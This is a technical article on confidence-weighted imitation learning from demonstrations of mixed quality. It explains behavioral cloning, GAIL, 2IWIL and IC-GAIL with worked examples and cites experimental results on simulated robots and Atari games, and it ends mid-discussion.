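# Confidence-weighted imitation learning from demonstrations of varying quality

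## Mixed-quality demonstrations and what a weight does

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a skill from recorded examples of someone performing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and language models, often because showing a task is easier than writing a numerical reward for it. The standard methods assume that the examples come from an expert. Confidence-weighted imitation learning drops this assumption. It gives each example a score for how likely it is to be good, and examples with higher scores count for more in training.

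A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states (such as the readings of a robot's cameras and joint sensors) and the actions that followed them. A single state-action pair is a sample, written x = (s, a). Training produces a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in state s. Each step of the task earns some reward, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks the later ones. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The demonstrations contain no rewards, so they don't indicate which actions are good.

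### Why imitation copies the average

Behavioral cloning, the simplest method, treats imitation as supervised learning. It picks the policy that minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over all samples, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. For a policy stored as a table with a row for each state, *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the probability of action a in state s as n(s,a)/n(s), the number of times the demonstrators took a in s divided by the number of times they were in s. If 70% of the drivers in the data cut a certain corner, the cloned policy cuts it 70% of the time.

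Robots mostly have continuous actions, so cloning can literally average different behaviors. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, modelled a dataset as several sub-policies, each governing its own region of the state space, and the learner as one linear policy with Gaussian noise. They proved that cloning sets the learner's parameter to the average of the sub-policies' parameters, weighted by each sub-policy's share of the samples. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but their simulated robot arm, controlled by a neural network, behaved in much the same way. They first trained it on 21 demonstrations each of picking up a block on the left, in the middle and on the right of a table. Then they cut one region to 9 demonstrations and raised the other two to 27. Success fell significantly in whichever region they cut. All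 the demonstrations came from the same trained expert, so the experiment isolates the effect of frequency and shows that cloning favors common behavior whether or not it is good.

More data of the same mixed quality does not remove the loss caused by the worse demonstrations. Suppose that a fraction η of the trajectories comes from the expert and the rest from a worse policy. Li and colleagues bound the return that cloning loses relative to the expert by two terms. The first shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is proportional to (1 − η) times the difference in return between the expert and the worse policy, and does not shrink with more trajectories. They also construct a case in which cloning does incur this second loss. The loss comes from wrong actions in states that the expert also visits; wrong actions elsewhere are nearly harmless.

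Adversarial imitation reaches the same average by another road. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted to avoid compounding error, in which a cloned policy slips into an unfamiliar state, has no example to follow there, and slips further. Their method, GAIL, has the policy act in the environment and compares the whole distribution of state-action pairs that it visits with the distribution in the demonstrations. The name for this distribution is the occupancy measure:

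ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) becomes a probability distribution when multiplied by 1 − γ. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which can be recovered by dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in s. A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure is therefore the same as the expert's policy. GAIL trains a policy to match it by using a discriminator, a classifier that learns to separate the policy's samples from the demonstrators'. The policy receives reward for samples that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations, and training alternates between the two.

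When demonstrations come from a mixture of demonstrators, GAIL tries to match the mixture's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon note that valid occupancy measures form a convex set, so a blend of two is also valid and has a corresponding policy. If GAIL worked perfectly on mixed data, it would learn the policy for the mixture's occupancy measure.

How much behavior cloning suffers from compounding error is still an open question. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the logarithmic loss, the amount of data needed does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the range of total payoffs and the complexity of the policy class are controlled. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still cautions that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs, because success depends on whether the demonstrations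 cover the states the policy encounters. All of this concerns how faithfully a policy can copy a demonstrator, which does not help when the demonstrator performs the task badly.

### Confidence and the Bayes identity

The remedy starts from a simple model of the data. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, write p_opt for the normalised occupancy measure of the optimal policy and p_non for that of all the other policies lumped together. The dataset is then a mixture:

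p(x) = α · p_opt(x) + (1 − α) · p_non(x)

Here α is the optimal share, the fraction of samples that come from the optimal policy. The confidence of a sample, r(x), is the probability that it came from the optimal policy, given what the sample is. Bayes' rule makes this r(x) = α · p_opt(x) / p(x), and rearranging gives the identity on which the whole approach rests:

p_opt(x) = r(x) · p(x) / α

The identity makes it possible to estimate an average over p_opt when only samples from p are available. The average loss over p_opt is Σ p_opt(x) · loss(x), which by the identity equals Σ p(x) · [r(x)/α] · loss(x). Training on the mixture with each sample's loss multiplied by r(x)/α is therefore equivalent, in expectation, to training on pure expert data. This technique is called importance sampling.

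Wu and colleagues apply this weight to GAIL by multiplying the demonstrators' half of the discriminator's objective by r/α and leaving the policy's half unchanged. Estimating the optimal share α needs no extra labelling because α is the average of r(x) over the mixture, so they use the mean score of the scored samples. A classifier can extend scores from a few labelled samples to the rest. Li and colleagues arrive at what is in effect the same weight, p_opt(x)/p(x), as the ratio of the expert's density to that of the pooled data.

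Confidence is a probability about where a sample came from, but it is easy to confuse with a rating of the action. If experts and novices visit a state equally often and all do the right thing there, the true confidence is α, perhaps 0.3. A human rater would most likely give it a 1.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "confidence". In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) define the best confidence as whatever makes the reweighted data yield the policy with the highest return. This is a weight, w(x), and need not be a probability. They also treat the reweighted data as the state-action distribution of some new policy. That may not hold for an arbitrary weight, because the environment's dynamics limit which distributions a policy can produce. It does hold for the true r/α, since weighting by it recovers p_opt.

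### What weighted cloning learns

In cloning, the weight goes straight onto the loss. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, write the general objective as the average of −f(s,a) · log π(a|s), where f is any weight function between 0 and 1; f = 1 everywhere is ordinary cloning. Take again a policy that is a plain table, and write w for the weight. In each state, training maximises Σ_a w(s,a) · n(s,a) · log π(a|s), subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum the derivative w(s,a) · n(s,a) / π(a|s) has to be the same for every action, and so

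π(a|s) = w(s,a) · n(s,a) / Σ_a' w(s,a') · n(s,a')

The policy is the action frequencies in the data, each multiplied by its weight and rescaled to sum to one. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that this result also holds for language-model fine-tuning, where the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Their weighted loss equals, up to a constant, a measure of the distance between the trained policy and this reweighted one. *MisoDICE* (2025) derives the same form for teams of agents, with an exponential as the weight.

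Suppose the data contain 100 samples from one state. The demonstrator took a good action, A, in 30 of them and a worse action, B, in the other 70. A rater gives A a confidence of 0.9 and B a confidence of 0.1.

| Action | Samples | Share under plain cloning | Confidence | Weighted count | Share under weighted cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30% | 0.9 | 27 | 27/34, about 79% |
| B | 70 | 70% | 0.1 | 7 | 7/34, about 21% |

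Dividing the weights by α (here 34/100) would not change the result, since it scales both rows equally. If the confidences are true probabilities, 79% is correct, because 34 of the 100 samples came from the optimal policy and 7 of those 34 were B, so the optimal policy takes B about a fifth of the time. But if the best policy always takes A, then B's confidence should have been 0, and the 0.1 only reflected the rater's hedging. In that case, a robot that samples its actions from the learned policy would get through ten such states in a row without a mistake about one time in ten. A robot that always takes the most probable action would make no mistakes, because the weights raised A's probability above one half.

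Weighting cannot produce an action that nobody demonstrated. If n(s,a) is zero, its product with any finite weight is also zero. Shu and colleagues make the same point about stored model responses, where further passes over the data cannot repair missing coverage. However, the limit applies to each state separately. A policy may take its approach from one trajectory and its grasp from another and do better than either, which is why Zhang and colleagues can hope to learn from a set with no optimal demonstration. A neural network can output an action that nobody demonstrated, but the action may be a bad one. If the network averages a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right, it may well drive straight into the obstacle that the demonstrators were avoiding.

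In cloning, multiplying the confidences of all actions in a state by the same factor has no effect, because the factor cancels. Confidences of 0.09 and 0.01 in the example would again give 27/34, and so would 9 and 1. The generous rater from above therefore does no harm by giving 1 instead of 0.3 to the only action in a state. The cancellation is exact when the policy is a table. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so the shared factor still affects how much each state influences the fit, as Shu and colleagues observe of prompts. In adversarial imitation the factor does not cancel even in theory, because the policy also has to match the states, and a rater who is generous about some states gives them too much weight in the target.

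### Samples, trajectories and demonstrators

The weights so far have each applied to a single state-action pair. One can also give a single weight to a whole trajectory, as in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023), or to a segment of a trajectory. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) lists all three options. An even coarser option is to give each demonstrator one weight and apply it to every sample from that person.

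Scoring samples, trajectories or demonstrators differs largely in how much labelling it requires. If ten people record 200 trajectories of 500 steps each, there are 100,000 samples to score, but only 200 trajectories or ten people. Scoring trajectories often takes little extra work, because it is obvious whether the robot completed the task, such as picking up a cup.

A coarse scheme cannot weight actions separately, because each action gets the average weight of the trajectories (or people) it occurs in. In the earlier example of 100 samples, suppose a good demonstrator supplied 20 of the As and 20 of the Bs, and a poor one supplied the other 10 As and 50 Bs. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two people, A's weighted count is 19 and B's is 23. A's share rises from 30% to 45%, compared with 79% when each sample had its own weight, and B is still the most probable action.

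Real robot data have this structure. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the pool includes the robot's own attempts, labelled by outcome, and a person may have intervened at any moment. Because a failed attempt can contain a good correction and a successful one can contain a fumble, the method weights short chunks of actions. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most existing methods apply quality at a coarse level such as the trajectory. That seems overstated, since Wu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both define their weights on single pairs.

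### Why score demonstrations at all

Wu and colleagues doubt that it is possible to collect only good demonstrations for many tasks, since attention lapses and even professionals make mistakes. They cite the average of 14.3 turnovers per game in the National Basketball Association. Their main argument is that scoring a demonstration is easier than giving a good one, because scoring requires knowing the right behaviour but not being physically able to perform it. An ordinary basketball fan could score the quality of plays he could never make. Discarding every imperfect demonstration is also wasteful when expert data are scarce, because most of a mediocre trajectory may be fine.

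The cost argument is plausible, but it rests on an example rather than a measurement, and people who work with robots are less sure of it. Xu and colleagues call human annotation laborious and expensive in fields such as medicine and industrial control. Zhang and colleagues add that a cautious person may give the same demonstration a lower confidence than an optimistic one would. Some flaws also don't show in the demonstration. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes an operator who teaches a robot to pick up a spoon by the edge of its head. The demonstration succeeds, so a rater would have little reason to mark it down, but the spoon is likely to slip when the robot tries the same grip.

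## Deciding whether to weight, and by what signal

Weighting requires labels, an extra classifier, or at least another constant to tune, and sometimes it gains nothing. To check whether it is likely to help, a team can first train two policies without weights. The first learns only from the expert set, a small collection of demonstrations known to be good. The second learns from the union of the expert set and the supplementary set, a larger collection of unknown quality, with every sample counting equally. If the union policy performs nearly as well as the expert, weighting can improve it only a little. If it performs worse than the expert-only policy, some of the supplementary data is harmful, and the team has to weight it or discard it. The result is harder to act on when the union policy beats the expert-only policy but falls well short of the expert.

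### What cloning the union can guarantee

Li and colleagues worked out when to expect each result, and they developed the theory further in the conference version of the same work, *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Their baseline is a policy cloned from the expert set alone. Suppose the task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. A policy stored as a table then makes no mistake in any state that appears in its N_E expert trajectories, and has to guess in the others. At any one step, the chance of meeting an unseen state is at most roughly |S|/N_E, where |S| is the number of states. A wrong guess can cost all the reward that remains, up to H, and there are H steps at which it can happen. The expected loss relative to the expert is therefore of the order of

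min{H, |S|H²/N_E}

where the H inside the brackets only reflects that no policy can lose more than everything. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the bound in this form and credits the analysis to Rajaraman and colleagues. The H² is a worst case. In experiments, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not grow with the length of the task, and on Atari games it even shrank slightly.

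For the union, let N be the total number of trajectories and η, as before, the expert's share of them. The rest come from a behaviour policy, which is whatever produced the supplementary data. The bound becomes, again up to a constant,

(1 − η)(V_expert − V_behaviour) + |S|H² log(N)/N

where V is a policy's expected return. The first term is the lasting loss from the worse demonstrations. The second is the expert-only bound with all N trajectories in place of N_E, at the price of a logarithm.

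Suppose a task has 100 steps and 20 states, the expert earns 90, the behaviour policy earns 40, and 10% of the data is from the expert. The first term of the union bound is then 0.9 × 50 = 45, however many trajectories the team collects. The expert-only bound is 200,000/N_E. With 1,000 expert trajectories it is 200, which exceeds the maximum possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. With 10,000 it is 20, and with 100,000 it is 2. Both bounds omit constants, so the exact point where they cross is meaningless, but only the expert-only bound keeps falling toward zero as the data grows.

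Li and colleagues prove with a simple example that the floor exists for some tasks. In the same state, the expert takes an action worth 1 and the behaviour policy takes an action worth 0, so the cloned policy errs with probability 1 − η. Always taking the most probable action would remove the loss at η = 0.6, but it would not help when experts are in the minority. At η = 0.1 the most probable action is the bad one, and the loss would rise from 45 to the full 50.

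### When the union does no harm

Pooling everything is safe in two cases. In the first, the behaviour policy is the same as the expert or close to it. The floor then vanishes or becomes small, and the learner benefits from all N trajectories. If only 10% of the data carries the expert label but the rest is just as good, pooling multiplies the useful data by ten. How close the two policies must be depends on the length of the task, because Li and colleagues can bound the difference in return only by a multiple of H² times the largest disagreement between the policies in any state. Over a long task, a small disagreement at every step may add up to a large difference in return.

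In the second case, the behaviour policy never visits a state that the expert visits. The cloned table computes action frequencies separately for each state, so the supplementary data does not change the rows for the expert's states. The union policy therefore has the same guarantee as the expert-only policy.

The second case shows why wrong actions do harm mainly in states that the expert also visits. A good policy rarely reaches the other states. If a driver takes a wrong turn and then wanders around an industrial estate for ten minutes, the turn does much more harm as a training sample than the wandering, even though the wandering makes up nearly all of the bad data.

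This reasoning depends on the policy being stored as a table. In a neural network, bad samples from the industrial estate can still change what the policy does at the junction. Even with a table, a policy that has already made the wrong turn uses the rows for the estate, so samples of a driver finding the way back are valuable, whoever recorded them.

### Full replay and noisy expert

Li and colleagues ran the two-policy comparison on four simulated robots that learn to run. For each robot, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, then gave the learner one expert trajectory and one of two supplementary sets. The "full replay" set holds a million samples from the expert's own training history. Much of this history is good because the agent reached expert level quickly. The "noisy expert" set holds ten clean expert trajectories and five more in which random actions replace the recorded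 ones. Those five contain the harmful combination of expert states and wrong actions. The scores are average returns over five training runs, and the last row rescales them so that a random policy gets 0% and the expert 100%.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning, expert set only | Cloning, union with full replay | Cloning, union with noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5229 | 1759 | 4932 | 3259 |
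| HalfCheetah | 11115 | 931 | 10566 | 5561 |
| Hopper | 3589 | 2468 | 3241 | 558 |
| Walker | 5082 | 1738 | 4462 | 518 |
| Average | 100% | 38% | 92% | 35% |

Full replay left little room for weighting to improve performance. The best of three weighting methods that Li and colleagues tried reached 94%, against 92% without weighting. The discriminator weighting of Xu and colleagues fell to 44%, so a team that weighted by default could have lost half of its performance.

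With the noisy data, the average of 35% combines two opposite results. On Hopper and Walker, the union policy scored less than a third of the expert-only score. On Ant it scored nearly twice the expert-only score and on HalfCheetah six times, presumably because the ten clean trajectories helped more than the five corrupted ones hurt. Ant and HalfCheetah are the in-between case, where the comparison does not settle whether weighting will help. The best weighted policy scored 9284 on HalfCheetah, far above the union's 5561, but on Ant the best reached 3270, practically the same as without weights. A team should therefore run the comparison on each task separately and, when the result is in between, try a weighted policy as well.

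The split was clearer in the five Atari games that Li and colleagues tested. Adding near-expert data to the expert set improved results in all five, raising the average from 32% to 50%. Adding data with corrupted action labels worsened results in all five, and the average fell to 27%.

Pooling might help less elsewhere than it did in the robot experiments, where the baseline was a single trajectory, which is very weak. A team with fifty good demonstrations would gain less from extra data and could be harmed by it just as much. Random actions are also a crude model of human error, because people tend to be slow or clumsy in consistent ways.

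### The same comparison on human data

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pooling on demonstrations that people recorded by steering a simulated robot arm. The demonstrations come from robomimic, a public benchmark that labels its operators by experience. The study used demonstrations from the two operators labelled Better and the two labelled Worse, on the tasks Square, in which the arm places a square nut on a rod, and Can, in which it moves a can between bins.

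On Square, adding Worse demonstrations to an equal number of Better ones raised the success rate at all four dataset sizes tested. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped about as much as adding 18 more Better ones would have. On this evidence, discarding the Worse data would be a mistake.

Yet a mixed set had to be larger than the separate results for Better and Worse demonstrations would predict. Within the benchmark's 25-second time limit, an all-Worse set had to be 1.55 times as large as an all-Better set to reach the same success rate. If Worse demonstrations were as useful in a mixed set as in an all-Worse one, a half-and-half set would have to be 1.22 times as large. It needed 13% more demonstrations than that (95% interval 6% to 21%). On Can, the excess was 9%.

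Giving every demonstration equal weight did not recover the 13%. "Unweighted" training in robomimic draws short sequences from anywhere in the data, so longer demonstrations count for more, and the slow Worse operators supplied 66% of the training sequences in a half-and-half set. When Guo and colleagues retrained with every demonstration counting equally, the excess was 14%, against 15% for the usual sampling in the same experiment. They also found that, with 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one Better operator beat the policy trained on both. Part of the excess seems to come from mixing people who work differently, and weighting by quality can't remove that part when both people are good.

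The time limit matters too. When the robot had 100 seconds on Square, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.11, because policies trained on Worse data take longer to finish. With 100 demonstrations, those policies succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while the success rate of policies trained on Better data rose only from 55% to 57%. On Can, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61. A team that doesn't mind a slow robot may need to down-weight its "bad" demonstrations only a little or not at all. All these results come from four operators and two simulated tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to other data.

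### From the available signal to a method

If the comparison suggests that weights could help, the choice of method depends mostly on what the team knows about its data. Every family of methods relies on an assumption in place of what the team doesn't know.

| What is available | Family of methods | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores for some samples | Extend the scores to the rest with a classifier and weight by them | The scores are real probabilities, and the scored samples resemble the rest |
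| Rankings of a few trajectories | Adjust the weights until the trained model agrees with the rankings | People can tell which trajectory is better, and the lesson carries over to unranked ones |
| A small expert set | Train a discriminator, often with positive-unlabeled learning, and weight by resemblance | The expert set covers the good ways of doing the task |
| Progress or success signals | Weight by predicted improvement, or filter by outcome | The signal gives credit to the actions that earned it |
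| Only the name of each demonstrator | Estimate each person's skill along with the quality of each sample | Skill differs between people, and their good and bad behaviour is otherwise alike |
| Nothing | Infer quality from the structure of the data | For most methods, good behaviour is the most common kind |

Confidence scores give the most information per label but demand the most from the person labelling. Wu and colleagues offer two methods for using them. Both build on GAIL, so *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) lists them as online methods, which need to run the policy in the environment while it learns. A hospital that can't let a half-trained policy treat patients would have to use the scores in behavioral cloning instead.

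Rankings require less of annotators, who don't have to choose a number, but some trajectories can't be ranked. *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (2023) gives the example of two routes of equal length through a maze. An annotator has no basis for ranking one above the other, and can at most judge that one group of routes looks more expert-like than another.

The two-policy comparison already requires an expert set, so a team that has run it can try this family of methods without further labelling. However, the discriminator may measure similarity to the expert set rather than quality. If all the experts grasp a mug by its handle, a good grasp around the body will get a low score.

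In robotics, success labels are often the easiest signal to collect. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* prefers them to human ratings partly because people's idea of a good demonstration doesn't always match what the robot can do. The method runs trained policies, records which runs succeed, and uses the outcomes to find demonstrations to remove. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains on failed as well as successful runs and learns a value function, an estimate of future reward, from their outcomes. It argues that a robot's own runs contain retries and adaptations that clean demonstrations mostly lack. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses a finer signal than success. It predicts how far the task has advanced and gives more weight to stretches of action after which the prediction rises. The last two methods depend on a learned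 predictor, so the policy will learn any fumbles that the predictor mistakes for progress.

Recording who gave each demonstration takes almost no effort. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict who recorded each sample and converts its predictions into quality scores. This works if everyone mixes the same good and bad behaviours in different proportions. If two equally skilled people have different habits, the classifier can still tell them apart, and the method may wrongly score one above the other. The method also needs at least one answer from an expert, because the data alone can't show which of the two kinds of behaviour is good. An earlier method, ILEED, also estimates each person's skill but, as Pan and colleagues note, models poor behaviour as choosing actions uniformly at random.

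Without any information about the quality of the demonstrations, a method has to rely entirely on assumptions about the data. Robust imitation learning, according to Pan and colleagues, assumes that expert data dominates the dataset. The survey describes another approach, which clones the data, uses the resulting policy to reweight the samples, and clones again. Suppose the weight is the probability that the last policy gave to the action. In a state where 30 samples show the good action and 70 the bad one, the first policy takes the bad action 70% of the time, the second 84% and the third 93%. If 70 samples showed the good action and 30 the bad one, the same procedure would remove the mistakes just as quickly.

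## Estimating confidence from a small labelled subset

Scoring every sample by hand is rarely practical. In the earlier example of 100,000 samples from ten people, a rater who took five seconds over each would need about 139 hours. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that only a small random subset has scores, and propose two methods that also use the unscored samples. One predicts the missing scores, and the other does not need them.

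### 2IWIL: predict the missing scores, then weight

Two-step importance weighting imitation learning, or 2IWIL, trains a classifier to score the unlabelled samples and then runs GAIL on the weighted data. The classifier gives each sample a number g(x), which should be high for samples from the optimal policy and low for the others. A loss function ℓ sets the penalty, which is ℓ(g) if the sample is in fact optimal and ℓ(−g) if it is not. Since a sample with confidence r is optimal with probability r, its expected penalty is

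r · ℓ(g) + (1 − r) · ℓ(−g)

The average of this over the data is the classifier's risk, which training should minimise. Unlabelled samples have no r, so they seem useless here. But the expected penalty also equals r · [ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + ℓ(−g), and the last term does not involve r. Any sample can help to estimate its average. Wu and colleagues assign a share β of that term to the unlabelled samples and leave the rest to the labelled ones:

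risk = average over labelled samples of { r · [ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + (1 − β) · ℓ(−g) } + average over unlabelled samples of { β · ℓ(−g) }

Every β between 0 and 1 gives the right risk in expectation, so β only affects how much the estimate varies between datasets. The best value depends on a covariance that takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues assume this covariance is small and use β = n_u/(n_u + n_c), where n_u and n_c are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled samples. All samples then count equally toward the average of ℓ(−g). With 20% of the data labelled, β is 0.8.

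They also prove a bound on the classifier's error, with one term for labelled samples and one for unlabelled samples. Each term typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples of that kind. At β = 0.8 the labelled term is about 5.5 times as large as the unlabelled term, so the guarantee depends mainly on the number of labelled samples.

The loss must be proper, meaning that the probability can be recovered from the output that minimises the expected loss. With the logistic loss, ℓ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)), the expected loss is lowest at g = log(r/(1 − r)), and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts this output back into r. The squared and exponential losses are also proper, but the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − g), is not. Its expected value is lowest at g = 1 whenever r is above one half and at g = −1 whenever r is below, so samples with confidences of 0.55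 and 0.95 would get the same score, which is enough to classify them but not to weight them by confidence.

Once every sample has a score, 2IWIL trains the discriminator d(x), which estimates how likely it is that a sample came from the demonstrations, to maximise

average over the policy's samples of log(1 − d(x)) + average over the demonstrations of (r(x)/α) · log d(x)

The policy receives −log(1 − d(x)) as its reward, as in GAIL.

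### Why the risk can go negative

A penalty should never be negative, but the estimate of the risk can be. Take a labelled sample with confidence 0.9, and suppose that the classifier's output for it is 3, which corresponds to a predicted confidence of 0.95. The logistic loss gives ℓ(3) ≈ 0.049 and ℓ(−3) ≈ 3.049. With β = 0.8 the sample contributes

0.9 × 0.049 + (1 − 0.9 − 0.8) × 3.049 ≈ −2.09

The unlabelled samples are supposed to offset the labelled sample's negative contribution. If one of them is just like the labelled sample and also gets an output of 3, it contributes 0.8 × 3.049 ≈ 2.44, and the sum is 0.35, the correct expected penalty. But a neural network can memorise a few labelled samples and treat them differently from everything else. If it outputs −3 for the unlabelled sample, that sample contributes only 0.04 and the sum is −2.05. Raising the output for the labelled sample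 from 3 to 10 would lower its contribution to −7, and still higher outputs would lower it without limit.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PN-GAIL* that this happens to any labelled sample whose confidence exceeds 1 − β. With 20% of the data labelled, this threshold is 0.2, so training can push the classifier to overrate even a rather bad sample. The unlabelled samples appear only in a term that pushes their scores down. The classifier therefore tends to overrate the labelled samples and underrate the others.

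Wu and colleagues saw negative risks and overfitting in their early experiments. Their remedy splits the estimate into two parts:

A = average over labelled samples of r · ℓ(g)

B = average over labelled samples of (1 − β − r) · ℓ(−g), plus β times the average over unlabelled samples of ℓ(−g)

B estimates the average of (1 − r) · ℓ(−g), which cannot be negative, so the training loss is A + max{0, B} instead of A + B. In the example with outputs of 3 and −3, B is about −2.10 and the correction replaces it with zero. The correction comes from positive-unlabeled learning, where it is used for the same purpose when training classifiers on a small expert set. It does not remove the imbalance, because it acts only on the total, and the classifier can still overrate individual labelled samples as long as B stays above zero.

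Liu and colleagues add a second balancing term, which lets the unlabelled samples help estimate ℓ(g) as well as ℓ(−g). The unlabelled term alone then pulls scores toward 0.5 instead of 0. They compared the two classifiers on held-out demonstrations with known scores, mostly those released by Wu and colleagues. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true confidence.

| Task | 2IWIL's classifier | Balanced classifier |
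|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.213 | 0.056 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.184 | 0.057 |
| Hopper | 0.307 | 0.169 |
| Pendulum | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Swimmer | 0.362 | 0.286 |
| Walker2d | 0.132 | 0.014 |

2IWIL's classifier makes very large errors on Hopper and Swimmer. For comparison, if a third of the samples are optimal, scoring every sample zero would give an average error of about 0.33.

### IC-GAIL: match the mixture instead of the expert

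Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the weights. The second method of Wu and colleagues, IC-GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence), avoids this by having no classifier. It does not try to extract the optimal samples from the data. It builds an imitation of the whole dataset, bad samples included, in which the policy's own samples stand in for the optimal ones:

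p'(x) = α · p_policy(x) + (1 − α) · p_non(x)

The discriminator compares p' with the real mixture p = α · p_opt + (1 − α) · p_non. Both contain the same non-optimal part, so they can be equal only if the policy's distribution equals p_opt. Samples from p are easy to get, because any demonstration will do, scored or not. For p_non, the method takes the labelled samples and weights each by (1 − r)/(1 − α), the counterpart of the weight r/α. The discriminator then maximises

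average over all demonstrations of log d(x) + α · average over the policy's samples of log(1 − d(x)) + average over labelled samples of (1 − r) · log(1 − d(x))

The drawback is that the policy accounts for only a fraction α of what the discriminator sees. When α is small, p' hardly changes whatever the policy does, and the reward becomes nearly constant. Suppose the policy currently behaves like the non-optimal demonstrators, and the optimal policy visits sample A twice as often as they do and sample B half as often. With pure expert data and a perfect discriminator, GAIL's reward would be 0.69 higher for A than for B. With IC-GAIL, the difference would be 0.24 when α is one third and only 0.04 when α is 0.05, which a reinforcement learner has trouble detecting in noisy experience.

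Wu and colleagues therefore replace α by a larger number, λ = max{τ, α}, and set the threshold τ to 0.7 in all their experiments. This speeds up learning but changes the target. The policy that makes the two mixtures equal now has the distribution

(α/λ) · p_opt + (1 − α/λ) · p_non

With α = 0.33 and λ = 0.7, the behaviour of a perfectly trained IC-GAIL policy would be about 48% optimal and 52% non-optimal. Returns average in the same proportions, so if the non-optimal demonstrators' return were half the optimal policy's, the trained policy's return would be about 74% of the optimal. Raising τ to 1 would give ordinary GAIL on the unweighted data.

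The experiments did not show a loss of this kind. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the bias but report that IC-GAIL still reached near-optimal performance on four of five tasks. They do not explain why the bias did so little harm. Since the objective does not explain this either, a team with a different α or worse demonstrators should not count on the same result.

### What the experiments tested

In each of the five tasks, a simulated robot learns to run, hop or swim. For each task, Wu and colleagues trained an optimal policy by reinforcement learning and saved two intermediate versions of it. They took the same number of samples from all three policies, so α was about one third, and a random 20% of the samples had confidence scores. This gave 500 scores on HalfCheetah, 400 on Walker2d, 120 on Ant, 5 on Swimmer and 4 on Hopper. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

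Both methods clearly beat GAIL trained on all the data without weights. They also beat GAIL trained on the labelled samples alone, even when it weighted those samples by their confidence scores. The labelled samples were too few to learn from, so the unlabelled data must have contributed. Both methods learned better policies when Wu and colleagues gave them more unlabelled data. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but generally performed better by the end of training. Where robot trials are expensive, 2IWIL may still be the better choice.

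The improvement was much smaller on Walker2d than on the other tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Walker2d confidence scores were not informative enough, because GAIL on the weighted labelled samples reached only 0.2 there, compared with at least 0.4 on the other tasks. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the optimal one. When Liu and colleagues reran both methods on the same demonstrations and scores, neither beat plain GAIL on Walker2d, which they attribute to the low average confidence of the Walker2d data.

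Wu and colleagues simulated the human rater in these experiments instead of asking people for scores. They trained a classifier beforehand on the demonstration data and used its output as the confidence. The simulated rater therefore estimated the exact quantity the theory requires, the probability that a sample came from the optimal policy. A person could hardly estimate this, because a single state of the Ant robot consists of 111 numbers and an action of 8 more. Even someone watching a video would have to judge how often the optimal policy behaves that way compared with two mediocre ones. The experiments show that a few accurate probabilities are enough to improve a policy, but not that people can supply them.

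Wu and colleagues tried to address this by adding random Gaussian noise to the scores, on Ant only, and found both methods "quite robust". But random noise is the mildest kind of error. The scores are simple multipliers in both methods' objectives, so noise that averages to zero cancels out over many samples, while a rater's consistent bias remains. Suppose a cautious rater gives 0.75 to samples that are certainly optimal and 0.25 to samples that certainly are not. If a third of the data is optimal, the weighted data would be 40% non-optimal, however many samples the rater scored. Liu and colleagues also tested their own method with random noise, on a pendulum task.

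### When the scores are ratings

Liu and colleagues also object to the 2IWIL weights themselves. In their example, the demonstrators take a poor action (confidence 0.2) five times as often as a good one (confidence 0.8). Multiplying frequency by confidence gives 1.0 for the poor action and 0.8 for the good one, so 2IWIL gives the poor action more weight.

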